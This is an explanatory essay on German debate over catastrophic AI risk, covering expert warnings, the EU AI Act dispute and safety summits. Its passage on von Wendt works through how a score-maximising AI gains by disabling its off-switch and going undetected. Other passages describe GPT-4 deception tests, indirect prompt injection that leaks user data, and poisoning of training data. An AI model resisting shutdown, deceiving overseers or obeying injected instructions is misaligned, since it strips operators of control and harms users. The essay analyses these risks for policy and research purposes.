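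They then list three kinds of extreme risk: large-scale social harm, malicious use, and an irreversible loss of human control. They describe how a system with an undesirable goal could escape control by winning people's trust, acquiring resources and exploiting security holes to spread across servers. They warn that this could lead to the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". They stress that nobody knows how to rule this out, and estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety.

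They want companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also want developers of the most dangerous systems to have to show that their plans keep the risk acceptable, as is required in aviation and medicine. Governments, they say, should be ready to license such systems, restrict their autonomy, and halt development when tests show worrying abilities.

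The paper gives no calculation for the figure of one third, and the figure's effect depends heavily on what counts as safety research. If training a chatbot to refuse rude requests counts, a company could reach a third without learning anything about how to control AI. The demand for a burden of proof is more precise, but it is also more troublesome for the industry, because the paper's premise is that nobody can yet meet it. Taken literally, the demand would stop the most capable systems until the science advanced enough to meet it.

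AlgorithmWatch's complaint that a focus on superintelligence places no burden on AI companies in the near term does not apply to this paper. Its authors also differed in what they feared. Philip Torr, of the University of Oxford, told the university that he considered the use of AI by governments and industry to control society one of the biggest immediate risks. He also signed the extinction statement.

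### Hoos's call for a ban

Hoos went furthest of the German signatories. On the December 2023 panel, the moderator asked him whether research on AGI was dangerous and needed more regulation. Hoos said he would risk a bold statement, then called for a ban on research that aims to create AGI today, adding "Punkt" ("full stop").

In the transcript from Science Media Center Germany, he agreed with Kersting that AGI was a long way off, and even granted that its probability might, philosophically speaking, be zero. He endorsed the warnings mainly because he thought society was not remotely ready to handle AGI responsibly, however near or far it was. He said that after the surprise of ChatGPT, very few people would still rule out another sudden leap, and he wanted people to come to their senses before it happened. He compared this to the threat from asteroids, which he said people should take seriously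 before astronomers find one that will hit in three years.

Hoos gave several reasons for thinking that AGI would go badly, starting with inequality. He asked how many people would still work in Musk's factories if Musk could build a robot that does every human job there. He was not persuaded that everyone could then lie on the beach, as some people suggest, because human intelligence has not been an unmixed blessing and he saw no reason to expect machine intelligence to be one. Even if everyone could, he said, people draw much of their sense of purpose from being useful.

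He turned to loss of control only after that. He saw no technical reason for progress to stop at the human level and expected it to continue quickly from there. He said developers could build in safeguards, but that intelligence is good at getting around them, which he thought Hollywood had for once shown rather well. At that point, he said, he would be enormously worried.

Hoos signed the extinction statement, but he hardly mentioned extinction when arguing for a ban. Most of his arguments would still hold if AGI always obeyed its owner.

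He also argued that part of the danger exists already, because people overrate the systems they have. We are used to judging people's education, and how seriously to take them, by how well they speak. ChatGPT speaks very well, so people credit it with abilities that usually go with such language in humans. Hoos thought experts make this worse when they call a tool "the AI", as if it were a person. On this point he sounds much like Jessica Heesen and the critics in the tradition of Weizenbaum.

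But this argument doesn't support the ban. If a tax office trusts a chatbot with decisions it can't make, the chatbot is too weak for the job, whereas loss of control involves a machine that is too strong. Stopping AGI research wouldn't help the tax office, nor would warning people not to overrate chatbots address the risk from AGI. Hoos can consistently worry about both problems, though he treated them as one danger that grows over time.

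He considered a ban reasonable even at a low probability of disaster because he thought we would lose little by it. In his view, specialised systems could do nearly everything people want from AI, including the jobs they would gladly hand over. He said that excellent programs for logic and mathematics already existed and that nobody needed to combine every ability in one system. If we would lose almost nothing by giving up AGI, then even a small chance of disaster justifies a ban. Someone who expects AGI to cure most diseases would need a much larger chance of disaster before agreeing, so the case for a ban depends on the benefits of AGI at least as much as on its risks.

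Hoos thought research directed at AGI could be restricted in the same way as human cloning. A scientist who wanted to clone people would get no grant in Germany, no job at a public institution and probably none in a biotechnology company. The pause letter he had signed that spring makes the same comparison in a footnote, which lists human cloning first among its examples of dangerous technologies that society has paused.

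Hoos's proposal has two problems. First, an inspector can recognise cloning, but AGI is an aim, so a company could pursue it by training an ever more general model and calling it an office assistant. Kersting had warned earlier in the briefing against rejecting something and then doing it under another name. A rule about computing power or tested abilities would be easier to enforce, but Hoos didn't propose one. Second, withholding grants and university jobs works on academics in Germany, but the people building the most general systems were in California and London. Hoos knew that such research was moving behind what he called hermetically sealed laboratory doors, and he considered this extremely dangerous in itself because the public could no longer get answers to legitimate questions. He didn't think publishing finished models was enough, since outsiders would still not know how the developers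 had trained them.

Hoos still supported AI research. Weeks before the panel, he and Geffner were among 19 leading researchers who sent the federal government proposals for more effective AI funding and new computing centres, according to FAU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) recommendations for the German government* (2023). He seems to have wanted much more research into smaller systems, trained on less but better data, that make up for human weaknesses instead of imitating humans. By 2025 he was explaining in more detail why he thought language models were the wrong approach.

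### Von Wendt's argument

The novelist Karl von Wendt has made the fullest German statement of the case that humans could lose control of AI. He earned a doctorate on AI in 1988, founded several companies, writes thrillers under the name Karl Olsberg and runs a blog on AI risks. In March 2024 a technology assessment journal published his conversation with Reinhard Heil, who was about to lead the ITAS study of uncontrollable AI. Charlotte Siegmann and Daniel Privitera, who made a similar case in Berlin, worked on policy.

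Heil and von Wendt first had to agree on what they were discussing. Von Wendt thinks people could lose control of an AI because it is smarter than humans, or because it has spread like a computer virus through so much infrastructure that nobody can remove it.

Von Wendt's argument starts from principal-agent theory in economics, which deals with what goes wrong when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, to do something. He gives the example of having a house built. It is hard to tell the builder exactly what you want, the builder would like to do as little as possible for the money, and you can't easily check the result because some faults show up only years later. He thinks all three problems are worse with AI, because we understand it less well than we understand people and can't sue it.

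The problems of explaining and checking carry over easily from builders to AI, but the conflict of interest doesn't, at least not by itself. A builder has a life outside the contract and would rather be at home, while a program has no private interests before somebody trains it. Heil pressed him on this, asking whether the argument requires an AI to develop its own goals and realise that control would help achieve them.

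Von Wendt answered with instrumental convergence. He argued that a system with any goal will acquire instrumental goals, such as not being switched off or given a different goal, if it can plan and its picture of the world includes itself. In his view, the conflict of interest then follows "almost inevitably", without anyone having programmed it.

Suppose a system scores 1 point if it finishes a task and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that its operators will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. Suppose it can also disable the switch, which takes some effort and leaves it with a 98% chance of finishing. That raises its expected score to 0.98, so a system designed only to maximize its score will disable the switch. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so the argument applies to making paperclips as well as to curing cancer.

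But operators may catch the attempt and shut the system down. If they do so with probability d, the system's expected score is 0.98 × (1 − d), which falls below 0.9 once d exceeds about 8%. A clumsy system therefore does best by behaving well, but a system skilled enough to go unnoticed does best by disabling the switch, and until it does so the two look equally well behaved. This is the most worrying part of von Wendt's case, because it implies that good behaviour in weaker systems is poor evidence that stronger ones will behave well.

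"Almost inevitably" is still too strong. The calculation assumes a system that maximises a fixed score, and how closely trained models resemble one is an open question. Stuart Russell has also proposed building systems that are unsure what people want. Such a system would have a reason to let people switch it off, because it would treat the attempt as information that it was doing something wrong. Nobody has shown that this works for large models, but the proposal shows that the conclusion depends on the design. Heil's institute evidently noticed this gap too, since it later put this question to bidders for its technical opinion.

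### Heil's objections

Heil was a sympathetic but sceptical interviewer. When von Wendt complained that Germany barely took the risks seriously, Heil objected that technology assessors, the German Ethics Council and many campaign groups had studied AI risks intensively. He conceded that uncontrollable AI had received less attention, and raised the distraction argument made by the columnist Sascha Lobo.

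Von Wendt said he could understand distrust of Musk and Altman, since they were doing everything they could to bring about the dangers they described. But he found it arrogant of Lobo to call other people who warn "useful idiots". As an example of such people he named Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist and Nobel laureate, who had put his name to an early version of the paper that Hutter co-wrote. He would rather people argued about the reasons for and against the risk than about anyone's motives. When von Wendt said that blind greed had often beaten reason, Heil agreed completely and answered that "greed eats brain" was probably the only real constant of human nature.

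Heil also asked whether the paperclip story, in which an AI destroys everything to make more paperclips, had anything to do with existing technology or was science fiction. Von Wendt admitted that the story exaggerates on purpose and offered a less far-fetched one. Because more computing power makes nearly any goal easier to reach, he said, a powerful AI might cover the world with server farms and heat the planet. Its makers could forbid that outcome because they know about it, but they might miss others, just as nobody knew to monitor carbon dioxide when industrialisation began.

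Heil then asked whether loss of control requires AGI, or whether specialised systems could bring it about. Von Wendt replied that human abilities are the wrong measure. An AI might be unable to fry an egg and still be dangerous if it can make long-term plans and is superhumanly good at manipulating people or machines. It could get humans to do the rest, as dictators do. This directly answers Kersting's pizza example, which von Wendt may or may not have known. He granted that GPT-4 and Gemini, the leading models of the time, were not yet agents of this kind, but that reassurance has not held since the attack on Hugging Face a little more than two years later.

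Heil's last objection was that, if all this is true, the only way out might be to give up AI or regulate it extremely strictly. Von Wendt didn't want to give it up. His favourite example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has helped medical research enormously and which he thinks will never develop instrumental goals. He would put the money into specialised systems like AlphaFold and stop developing general ones until people understand how to control them. He therefore supported demands for a moratorium to slow what he called a race across a minefield.

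Hoos had already made nearly the same proposal for different reasons. Both men argued that specialised AI can deliver most of the benefits, but they did so before general models began to solve famous problems in mathematics. It has since become harder to argue that the world would lose little by doing without general models.

### Safety research without the warning

Few of the researchers in Germany who study dangerous AI behaviour have publicly warned of extinction. Thilo Hagendorff in Stuttgart and Jonas Geiping in Tübingen lead two of the country's best-known groups in the field, but neither is among the published signatories of the extinction statement or the red lines call. That doesn't prove they disagree, and Geiping was still a postdoctoral researcher in the United States when the extinction statement was published in May 2023.

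Hagendorff studies language models somewhat as a psychologist studies people, by giving them test situations and recording what they do. In *Deception abilities emerged in large language models* (2024), he gave models short scenarios in which a character could reach a goal by misleading somebody. GPT-4 chose the deceptive option in the simple scenarios about 99% of the time, while early models had shown no ability to deceive. In harder scenarios, where the other character expected a lie, GPT-4 succeeded about 71% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Prompts that encouraged a manipulative attitude also made models deceive more often in tasks that did not require deception.

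People who fear loss of control can cite this result, since a system has to be able to deceive before it can hide anything. But Hagendorff's scenarios mostly tested whether a model understands how deception works, and did not show that it would deceive its makers to protect a goal of its own. A chatbot may be able to plot a lie in a story without being dangerous.

The Tübingen researchers work more like security engineers. Geiping's group looks for inputs that make a model ignore its rules, and for ways to defend against them. Maksym Andriushchenko, who runs another group there, earlier helped build AgentHarm, a set of 110 harmful tasks that tests whether AI agents refuse to carry out multi-step crimes. Sahar Abdelnabi came from Saarbrücken, where she and her colleagues described *indirect prompt injection* in early 2023. In this attack, the attacker hides an instruction in a web page or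 email. An AI assistant that reads the text for its user may follow the instruction and, for example, send the user's private data to the attacker.

A bank has to solve that problem even if AGI never arrives. Most work in this field is also needed with or without AGI, so a researcher can spend a career on AI safety without having a view on extinction. Conversely, Behnke or Weickert could sign the statement without changing anything in their laboratories.

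Geiping has even published work that makes one kind of oversight harder. Many safety researchers want models to write out their reasoning so that people can read it and catch bad intentions early. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and his co-authors trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can think longer by repeating an internal computation, without writing anything down. This improved the small model's reasoning, as they had intended. A reader mainly afraid of losing control would probably see the missing text as a drawback.

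## The federal government in 2023: innovation first, and the dispute over rules for large models

Hutter and his co-authors wanted governments to be ready to license the most dangerous AI systems and, if necessary, to halt their development. But German ministers in 2023 worried mostly that Germany would miss out on AI. In November they tried to replace binding EU obligations for the makers of large models with codes of conduct.

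### Official opinion before the warnings

From 2018 to 2020, a Bundestag inquiry commission of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts drew up recommendations on AI. Its working groups covered the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. None was devoted to superintelligence or loss of control. The commission's guiding idea was "human-centred AI", and it mainly discussed systems that companies and public authorities were already using or might soon buy. That focus was reasonable at the time, but it left the ministries with little parliamentary work on these risks to draw on when the warnings came.

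The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises the government and parliament, published its report on humans and machines on 20 March 2023, two days before the date on the pause letter. In its press release, the council demanded that AI extend human flourishing and not diminish it (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2023). The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023) explains that the council wanted to find out what happens when people delegate to machines tasks that only humans used to do, and how people are affected when machines help make decisions about them. The council studied medicine, schools, public communication and public administration.

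The Council discussed "strong AI", but used the term for a machine with mental states, insight and feelings. It doubted that machines could have these and concluded that they cannot bear responsibility. That may well be right, but loss of control doesn't require a machine with feelings. The Council worried that people would voluntarily hand over their decisions to machines. Reinhard Heil's defence of the Council against Karl von Wendt was therefore fair only for risks other than loss of control.

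On 9 March 2023 the ministry for digital affairs and transport answered questions about ChatGPT from members of the right-wing AfD. In the federal government's reply, *Zum Textgenerator ChatGPT des Unternehmens Open AI*, the ministry saw great potential for language models in public administration and listed fundamental rights, copyright, data protection, discrimination, reliability and computing costs as matters to examine. The cybersecurity authority BSI had already tested ChatGPT for security, and the national metrology institute had also tried it.

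The minister, Volker Wissing, had also visited OpenAI. According to the reply, Sam Altman and his staff showed him ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2, confirmed that they were working on watermarks for generated text, and said that training was very expensive. The reply doesn't mention any conversation about dangerous AI, but the AfD members had asked only about data, so this is weak evidence that there was none.

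### The ministers and the pause letter

In April, less than three weeks after the pause letter made the news, Wissing told the newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* that AI's abilities were breathtaking and that it would change our lives fundamentally, "and for the better" (Block and Uhlenbroich, 2023, *WISSING-Interview*). He wanted a European legal framework quickly, before it was too late for sensible regulation. The dangers he named were manipulation and totalitarian states that use AI to restrict freedom.

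When interviewers asked him about Italy, where the authorities had stopped ChatGPT from using Italians' data, he also called a ban "the completely wrong way". He argued that if every European country followed Italy, nobody would develop AI in Europe, and Europeans would have to use Chinese and American systems. His remark about a ban is easy to mistake for an answer to the pause letter, which neither he nor his interviewers mentioned.

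Other officials wanted AI to be regulated according to its use, and by the EU. The BSI (2023) told a Bundestag committee in May that rules for generative AI should depend on the risk and the application. In July, Anna Christmann, the economics ministry's commissioner for the digital economy, said in Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2023) that Germany planned no AI rules of its own. At a briefing recorded in Science Media Center's *Regulierung von KI*, the legal expert Matthias Kettemann called talk of humanity's extinction scaremongering that pushed aside smaller but existing dangers. He later attacked the "killing machine" story in *Der Spiegel*.

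The government's clearest answer to the pause letter came from the economics ministry under Robert Habeck, in another reply to the AfD. The AfD members asked whether the government knew of the proposed moratorium and shared the worry about uncontrollable AI and, if so, whether it thought a moratorium suitable and enforceable. In the Bundesregierung's *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, the ministry replied only that the government knew of the proposal and that the discussions about it "seem to have ebbed away". It sent the reply on 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

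So the government left open whether it shared the worry. It did recognise the risks of errors, hate speech, disinformation, manipulation and discrimination. It also wrote that the inherent risks of such systems materialise only when somebody applies them. Taken literally, this rules out a system becoming dangerous during training or testing, before anyone applies it. Officials may not have meant that, since they were answering questions about a law on products, but they based their position in Brussels on the same principle.

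The ministry also refused to support requiring developers to give independent researchers interfaces for studying their models. It wrote that research on generative AI was possible anyway. Nobody had asked about the extinction statement, and neither Wissing nor Habeck seems to have responded to it publicly in any detail.

### A law about uses meets models with many uses

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product-safety law that sorts AI systems by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its maker has to meet strict requirements, while the maker of a spam filter has almost none. Sorting by use doesn't work well for a *foundation model*, the usual term in 2023 for a large model usable for many tasks. Its developer can't know whether a customer will use it to rank applicants or to write birthday poems.

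In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the developers themselves. In the final talks between Parliament, the Commission and the member states, Spain negotiated for the member states and proposed two tiers of duties. All developers would have some duties, and those with "high-impact" models would also have to let people try to make a model misbehave before release (*red teaming*) and let outsiders audit it afterwards. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis 2023) describes how the talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept the proposal.

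Eight days later, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in a short joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They repeated that the risks lie in the application rather than the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models, rejected the two tiers, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

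The mandatory part was a *model card*, the developer's description of what a model can do and where its limits are. It could include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red teaming. A new governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer who broke the code of conduct, and the body would publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first.

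Suppose a developer's card says that a model won't write malicious software, and a customer finds that it will. The customer reports this, the authority makes the suspicion public, and the developer ignores it. Nothing more would happen until the end of an observation period. Even then, the three governments would consider sanctions only after an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting themselves. A developer who truthfully wrote on the card that the model helps with malicious software might not have broken those rules.

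For the content of the codes, the three governments pointed to principles that the G7 (2023) had just adopted with Germany's agreement. On 30 October, G7 leaders had called on developers of advanced AI to commit to a voluntary code of conduct. The risks that developers should look for under this code include models that copy themselves or train other models. The German government was therefore willing to name something close to loss of control in a voluntary code, days before it blocked binding rules for the models concerned.

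### The case for waiting

Wissing defended the joint paper, telling Reuters in remarks that The Decoder reported that Germany had to regulate "the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to play in the top AI league. On 1 December he said he wanted neither a race to regulate nor a race to deregulate, according to *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023), an announcement by the digital industry association Bitkom.

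Björn Ommer, whose Munich group helped to invent the image generator Stable Diffusion, explained the main argument for the proposal at a January 2024 briefing, Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024). He said that an atomic bomb has one purpose but generative AI has millions of uses, so a rule about the technology affects the welcome uses as well as the unwelcome ones. He feared that small companies would need more lawyers than developers, while large ones could easily afford the paperwork and would be shielded from competition.

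A commentator in the cultural newspaper Politik & Kultur had mocked a similar thought when answering remarks by Claudia Roth, the federal commissioner for culture. The commentator added ironically that the atom bomb isn't a problem either, only how we deal with it. The commentator thought AI could destroy the world, but feared that people would lose the ability to tell truth from lies.

There was also no good way to measure which models were dangerous. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a European industry association, objected that the category of "high-impact" models could not be measured at all. Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt an der Oder who strongly opposed the joint paper, conceded part of this at a briefing on 7 December, Science Media Center's *AI Act* (2023). He said that testing methods lagged behind the models, and that a senior OpenAI researcher had admitted not fully understanding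 them.

Another worry, which Hacker also shared, was dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2022, he said, 73% of large models came from the United States, 15% from China and under 10% from the EU. He imagined Donald Trump returning to office and threatening to cut off Europe's access to American models unless Europe stopped helping Ukraine. Hacker thought Europe should respond with funding. Germany had failed to fund a national initiative for large models that would have cost €200–300 million, although it had just promised €10 billion for a chip factory.

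### Aleph Alpha and the rest of German industry

Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that built its own language models, had just raised about $500 million. Bareis writes that Germany, France and Italy acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and its French counterpart Mistral. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who spoke alongside Hacker, also suspected strong lobbying. Hacker said it was surely no coincidence that the countries with promising developers wanted low requirements. He guessed that their governments also wanted to show investors that Europe stood for more than regulation.

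None of them had documents showing who had asked for what, so it is uncertain how much influence Aleph Alpha had. The government's position also predated the dispute, and most of industry already supported it, so the start-up did not have to persuade ministers of it. Wissing had opposed strict regulation in January, and in October the whole government had argued for rules on applications. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) had asked for the same in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), and business leaders had called for changes to the draft in the *Open Letter EU AI Act* (2023) in June. An alliance of 15 trade associations led by CCIA Europe likewise wanted rules only for high-risk applications.

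The German AI Association, which represents AI companies, however, wanted more regulation of large models than the German government did. On 30 November the association (2023), whose head had signed the June letter, supported a clearly defined list of minimum requirements for a clearly defined group of foundation-model developers. It particularly supported duties towards the companies that build such models into their own products.

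Hacker called the government's calculation naive and argued that binding duties for developers of large models made economic sense. Germany had two notable developers, Aleph Alpha and Nyonic, but far more companies that used other people's models. If the developers had no binding duties, these companies would have to find and fix the same faults themselves, perhaps a thousand times over.

### What was wrong with self-regulation

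Wachter compared foundation models to a mountain spring that supplies many households. She argued that it is better to clean lead out of the spring than to force every household to install a filter, though she wanted both. She also found it strange to argue that foundation models have too many uses for anyone to foresee the risks. If that is true, she said, they are a high-risk technology by definition.

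She found the proposal for self-regulation almost outrageous. Lawyers call a rule that nobody can enforce a *lex imperfecta*, an imperfect law. Both she and Hacker gave the example of Elon Musk, who had simply taken Twitter out of the EU's voluntary code against disinformation.

Bareis objected that the codes would be lofty principles without any outside check or sanctions. This is slightly unfair, because the three governments proposed a body that could check model cards and did not rule out later sanctions. But the body would have had hardly any power until then, and Bareis was right to ask how a rule can be mandatory if nobody enforces it. Bareis also reports that AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that a weakened or failed AI Act would be remembered as a "historic failure".

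Hacker answered the worry about costs with an estimate from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Developing a top model cost about €60 million, and complying with Parliament's proposal would add about 1%:

€60,000,000 × 0.01 = €600,000.

That is about 0.1 percent of the money Aleph Alpha had just raised. The estimate came from an organisation that favoured regulation, and it covered only very large models. In January, Hacker himself called compliance costs a considerable hurdle for small and medium-sized companies whose systems fall into the high-risk class. He had no such sympathy for developers of foundation models, and he used Wissing's football image against him, saying that anyone who wants to play in the Champions League has to follow its rules and can't ask for ten substitutions.

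Wachter wanted the models regulated because of discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. Hacker was more concerned about malicious software and terrorists getting help with biological or chemical weapons. He wanted to forbid developers from releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download, because users can easily remove the safeguards. Both wanted independent researchers to have a right of access to the models, a proposal the government had rejected in October. Neither based their case on extinction or loss of control.

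Bareis was even more dismissive of such talk. In the same article, he accused technology companies of using an "alarmist and messianic narrative" about ChatGPT to put pressure on regulators. In 2026, as lead author of the ITAS review, he advised policymakers not to prioritize the risk of AI escaping control. Urs Gasser told TUM in April 2023 that a pause wouldn't help, but he thought a technical inspection agency for AI made good sense.

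Yet people who did fear extinction wanted much the same from Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, campaigned to keep binding rules for foundation models in the law, and Daniel Privitera in Berlin proposed strict rules for only the strongest models. The two camps could oppose the German government together because a duty to test models before release serves both, since the same testers can check for discrimination and for help with weapons. Their demands, at least, fit poorly with AlgorithmWatch's later claim that people working on near-term and long-term risks cannot cooperate.

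In the joint paper, ministers cite competitiveness as their reason for resisting regulation and never mention the warnings of human extinction.

### Where to draw the line

If the strongest models were to have extra duties, the negotiators needed a way to recognise them. They settled on the amount of computation used in training. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 2, one of the best freely available models of 2023, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

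The Spanish government had suggested a threshold of 10^26, over a hundred times as much. Hacker thought this wouldn't cover even GPT-4 and preferred 10^24, just above Llama 2. Wachter didn't want to rely on computation, because small models can also do serious harm. Hacker agreed that harm was what mattered, but defended a computation threshold as a stand-in until better tests existed. The threshold would only create a presumption, so officials could add a smaller model to the list and a developer could try to show that a larger one was harmless.

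The final law sets the threshold for the stricter tier at 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. No European company was known to have trained a model using that much by the end of 2023, so the stricter tier would at first have applied only to Aleph Alpha's big American competitors. This makes Germany's opposition to the two tiers look rather odd. Its position makes more sense if the ministers were thinking of what Aleph Alpha might become, or objected to rules for models on principle.

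### Outvoted in all but name

On 8 December 2023 the negotiators reached a political agreement that set two tiers of binding duties for large models. When the nearly final text leaked in January, Hacker told journalists that the "fundamental opposition" of Germany, France and Italy had very probably failed. He put the chance that the law would pass at 85%.

Germany, France and Italy could still have tried to block the law. Doing so takes at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The three have about 84, 68 and 59 million people, together roughly 47% of the total, so they needed only one more country. Hacker named Hungary as the obvious candidate, since it had already announced its opposition. But he thought siding with Hungary against its other partners would use up a great deal of Germany's political capital. In the end, every member state, including Germany,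 voted for the law. *Defining the Future*, a study of the law's history, dates Parliament's final vote to 13 March 2024.

The law now calls foundation models general-purpose AI models. Every developer of such a model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and summarise the training data. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them (including by red teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines.

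The German government did keep part of what it wanted. Developers can use a code of practice to show that they meet their duties, which Hacker welcomed because such a code draws on the industry's knowledge and can be changed faster than a law. The legislators also kept the G7 list of risks. Their explanatory passage on systemic risk includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and unintended problems of control.

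## Germany after the Bletchley summit

Germany took part in the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, a week after the economics ministry told the AfD that talk of a moratorium seemed to have died down. Chancellor Olaf Scholz did not attend. Italy's Giorgia Meloni was the only G7 head of government to join the host, Rishi Sunak. Germany signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China.

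The signatories wrote that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is diplomatic language for something close to loss of control. The declaration does not mention extinction, but it went further than German ministers had at home, where they had left open whether they shared the worry.

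The Bletchley Declaration committed Germany to very little that anyone could enforce. Its signatories resolved to identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies, which could include safety tests and more expertise within the state. A smaller group of governments, including Germany's, also agreed with the leading AI companies that states should help test models before and after release. In Brussels on 10 November, Germany rejected binding duties for the makers of those models.

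The German government later described the summit declarations as legally non-binding, but pointed out that such texts can end up in law. The AI Act's mention of unintended control problems, for example, follows the Bletchley wording almost exactly.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it were able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Germany signed the statement too. Karl von Wendt had made a similar argument in Karlsruhe's technology assessment journal two months earlier, but nobody in Berlin seems to have pointed out the similarity.

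The EU and ten countries, including Germany, also issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on cooperation between AI safety institutes. An *AI safety institute* is a state body that tests frontier models and advises its government on their risks. Britain founded the first in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was mostly about investment and access to AI. Germany signed the final statement, which hardly deals with extreme risks. Britain and the United States did not sign, and the British government complained that the text did too little about national security. India hosted the fourth, the "AI Impact Summit", in New Delhi in February 2026, and of the four only Bletchley had "safety" in its title.

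### Krüger and the international report

The British government also launched an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI at Bletchley, led by Yoshua Bengio. Each participating government could send an expert. Germany appointed Antonio Krüger, the chief executive of DFKI, who was one of 96 experts involved in the January 2025 edition, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*. The national representatives commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided the final text, so Krüger did not necessarily agree with everything in it.

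Krüger called the report a good and comprehensive assessment of the risks. He saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems, which could gradually influence society if they became part of everyday life without working in people's interests. DFKI's press office mentioned loss of control in one sentence, as a controversial point. This was fair, because according to the report, experts disagreed widely about how likely it was but broadly agreed that the systems of the time were not capable of it.

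Krüger doubted that regulation was enough, but he did not call it useless or ask for less of it. He wanted Germany and Europe to invest more in safety technology and to treat innovation as a solution, "not just aiming to contain risks with the help of regulation." The German version, DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), also has *nicht nur* ("not only").

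He instead recommended the kind of research DFKI does, on neurosymbolic systems, which combine machine learning with formalised knowledge. The press office listed the center's own projects on trustworthy AI. In one of them, researchers study the conditions under which a person can intervene in a running system, which is about the closest any listed project comes to the problem of loss of control. DFKI depends partly on public funding, so it has an obvious interest in recommending more research, but the recommendation may still be right. It works well for faults that annoy customers, because a company whose chatbot invents court rulings will pay for a better method even if no law requires one. It works less well when companies are racing each other, because a company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

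A year later Krüger, the government's own appointee, said in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed its own AI safety institute to follow the technology and continuously advise the government. This doesn't contradict what he said in 2025, since an institute that only tests and advises is not a regulator.

### Outside the network

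In November 2024, the existing institutes met in San Francisco and formed an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They wanted to share research and agree on how to test models, so that one country's results would be useful in another.

Fox and Leicht (2025) pointed out in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that Germany and Italy were the only countries to have signed the Seoul text on institutes without joining the network. Fox and Leicht worked for KIRA, a Berlin think tank that was campaigning for a German institute. They described Germany's participation as indirect at best, through the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The immediate reason for Germany's absence was that it had no institute to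 send.

It is less clear whether Germany had broken a promise. Fox and Leicht wrote that Germany had recommended in Seoul that states set up institutes, and that nothing had happened since. In July 2025 the government told parliament that the countries in Seoul had declared an intention to cooperate on safety research, and that research programmes and supervisory authorities could contribute to this alongside institutes (Bundesregierung 2025). The declaration does mention such bodies, so this looser reading is defensible, but under it almost every country would already have met the commitment with its existing universities and regulators.

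### What Germany had instead

The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity authority, was the closest thing the country had to a national body for testing AI. It had tested ChatGPT in 2023, and in July 2025 the government said the BSI needed new powers to supervise the cybersecurity of AI systems effectively.

A second federal body, the Cyberagentur, funds research on future cybersecurity. It set aside €25 million for phases two to five of a competition called "Robust and Secure Machine Learning", and started the third phase in December 2024 with three research teams. According to Cyberagentur (2024), one team is building metrics and tools for developing machine-learning systems whose security people can vouch for. Another is designing pairs of AI agents, in which one attacks a system and the other defends it, so that both improve. The third is working on a framework for checking whole applications,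 with an operations center as the common interface. The team with the best research and the best proposal will continue alone in a sixth phase, about three years after the third began.

In the third phase the teams concentrate on training data. Suppose a government situation centre uses software to recognise military vehicles in satellite images, and an attacker slips a few hundred wrongly labelled pictures into the training set. The software may then miss the vehicles the attacker wants to hide, while doing well on every ordinary test. Daniel Gille, who heads the programme, thinks many later security problems stem from incomplete, badly labelled or manipulated data.

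The Cyberagentur's work is useful, but it aims to protect AI systems from people who tamper with them. The agency did not set out to test whether a frontier model deceives its developers. Those who fear loss of control worry that an AI system could endanger people even when nobody has tampered with it and it is working exactly as its training shaped it. The two concerns overlap in places, since an attacking agent that finds holes in a defence can also find holes in a safeguard.

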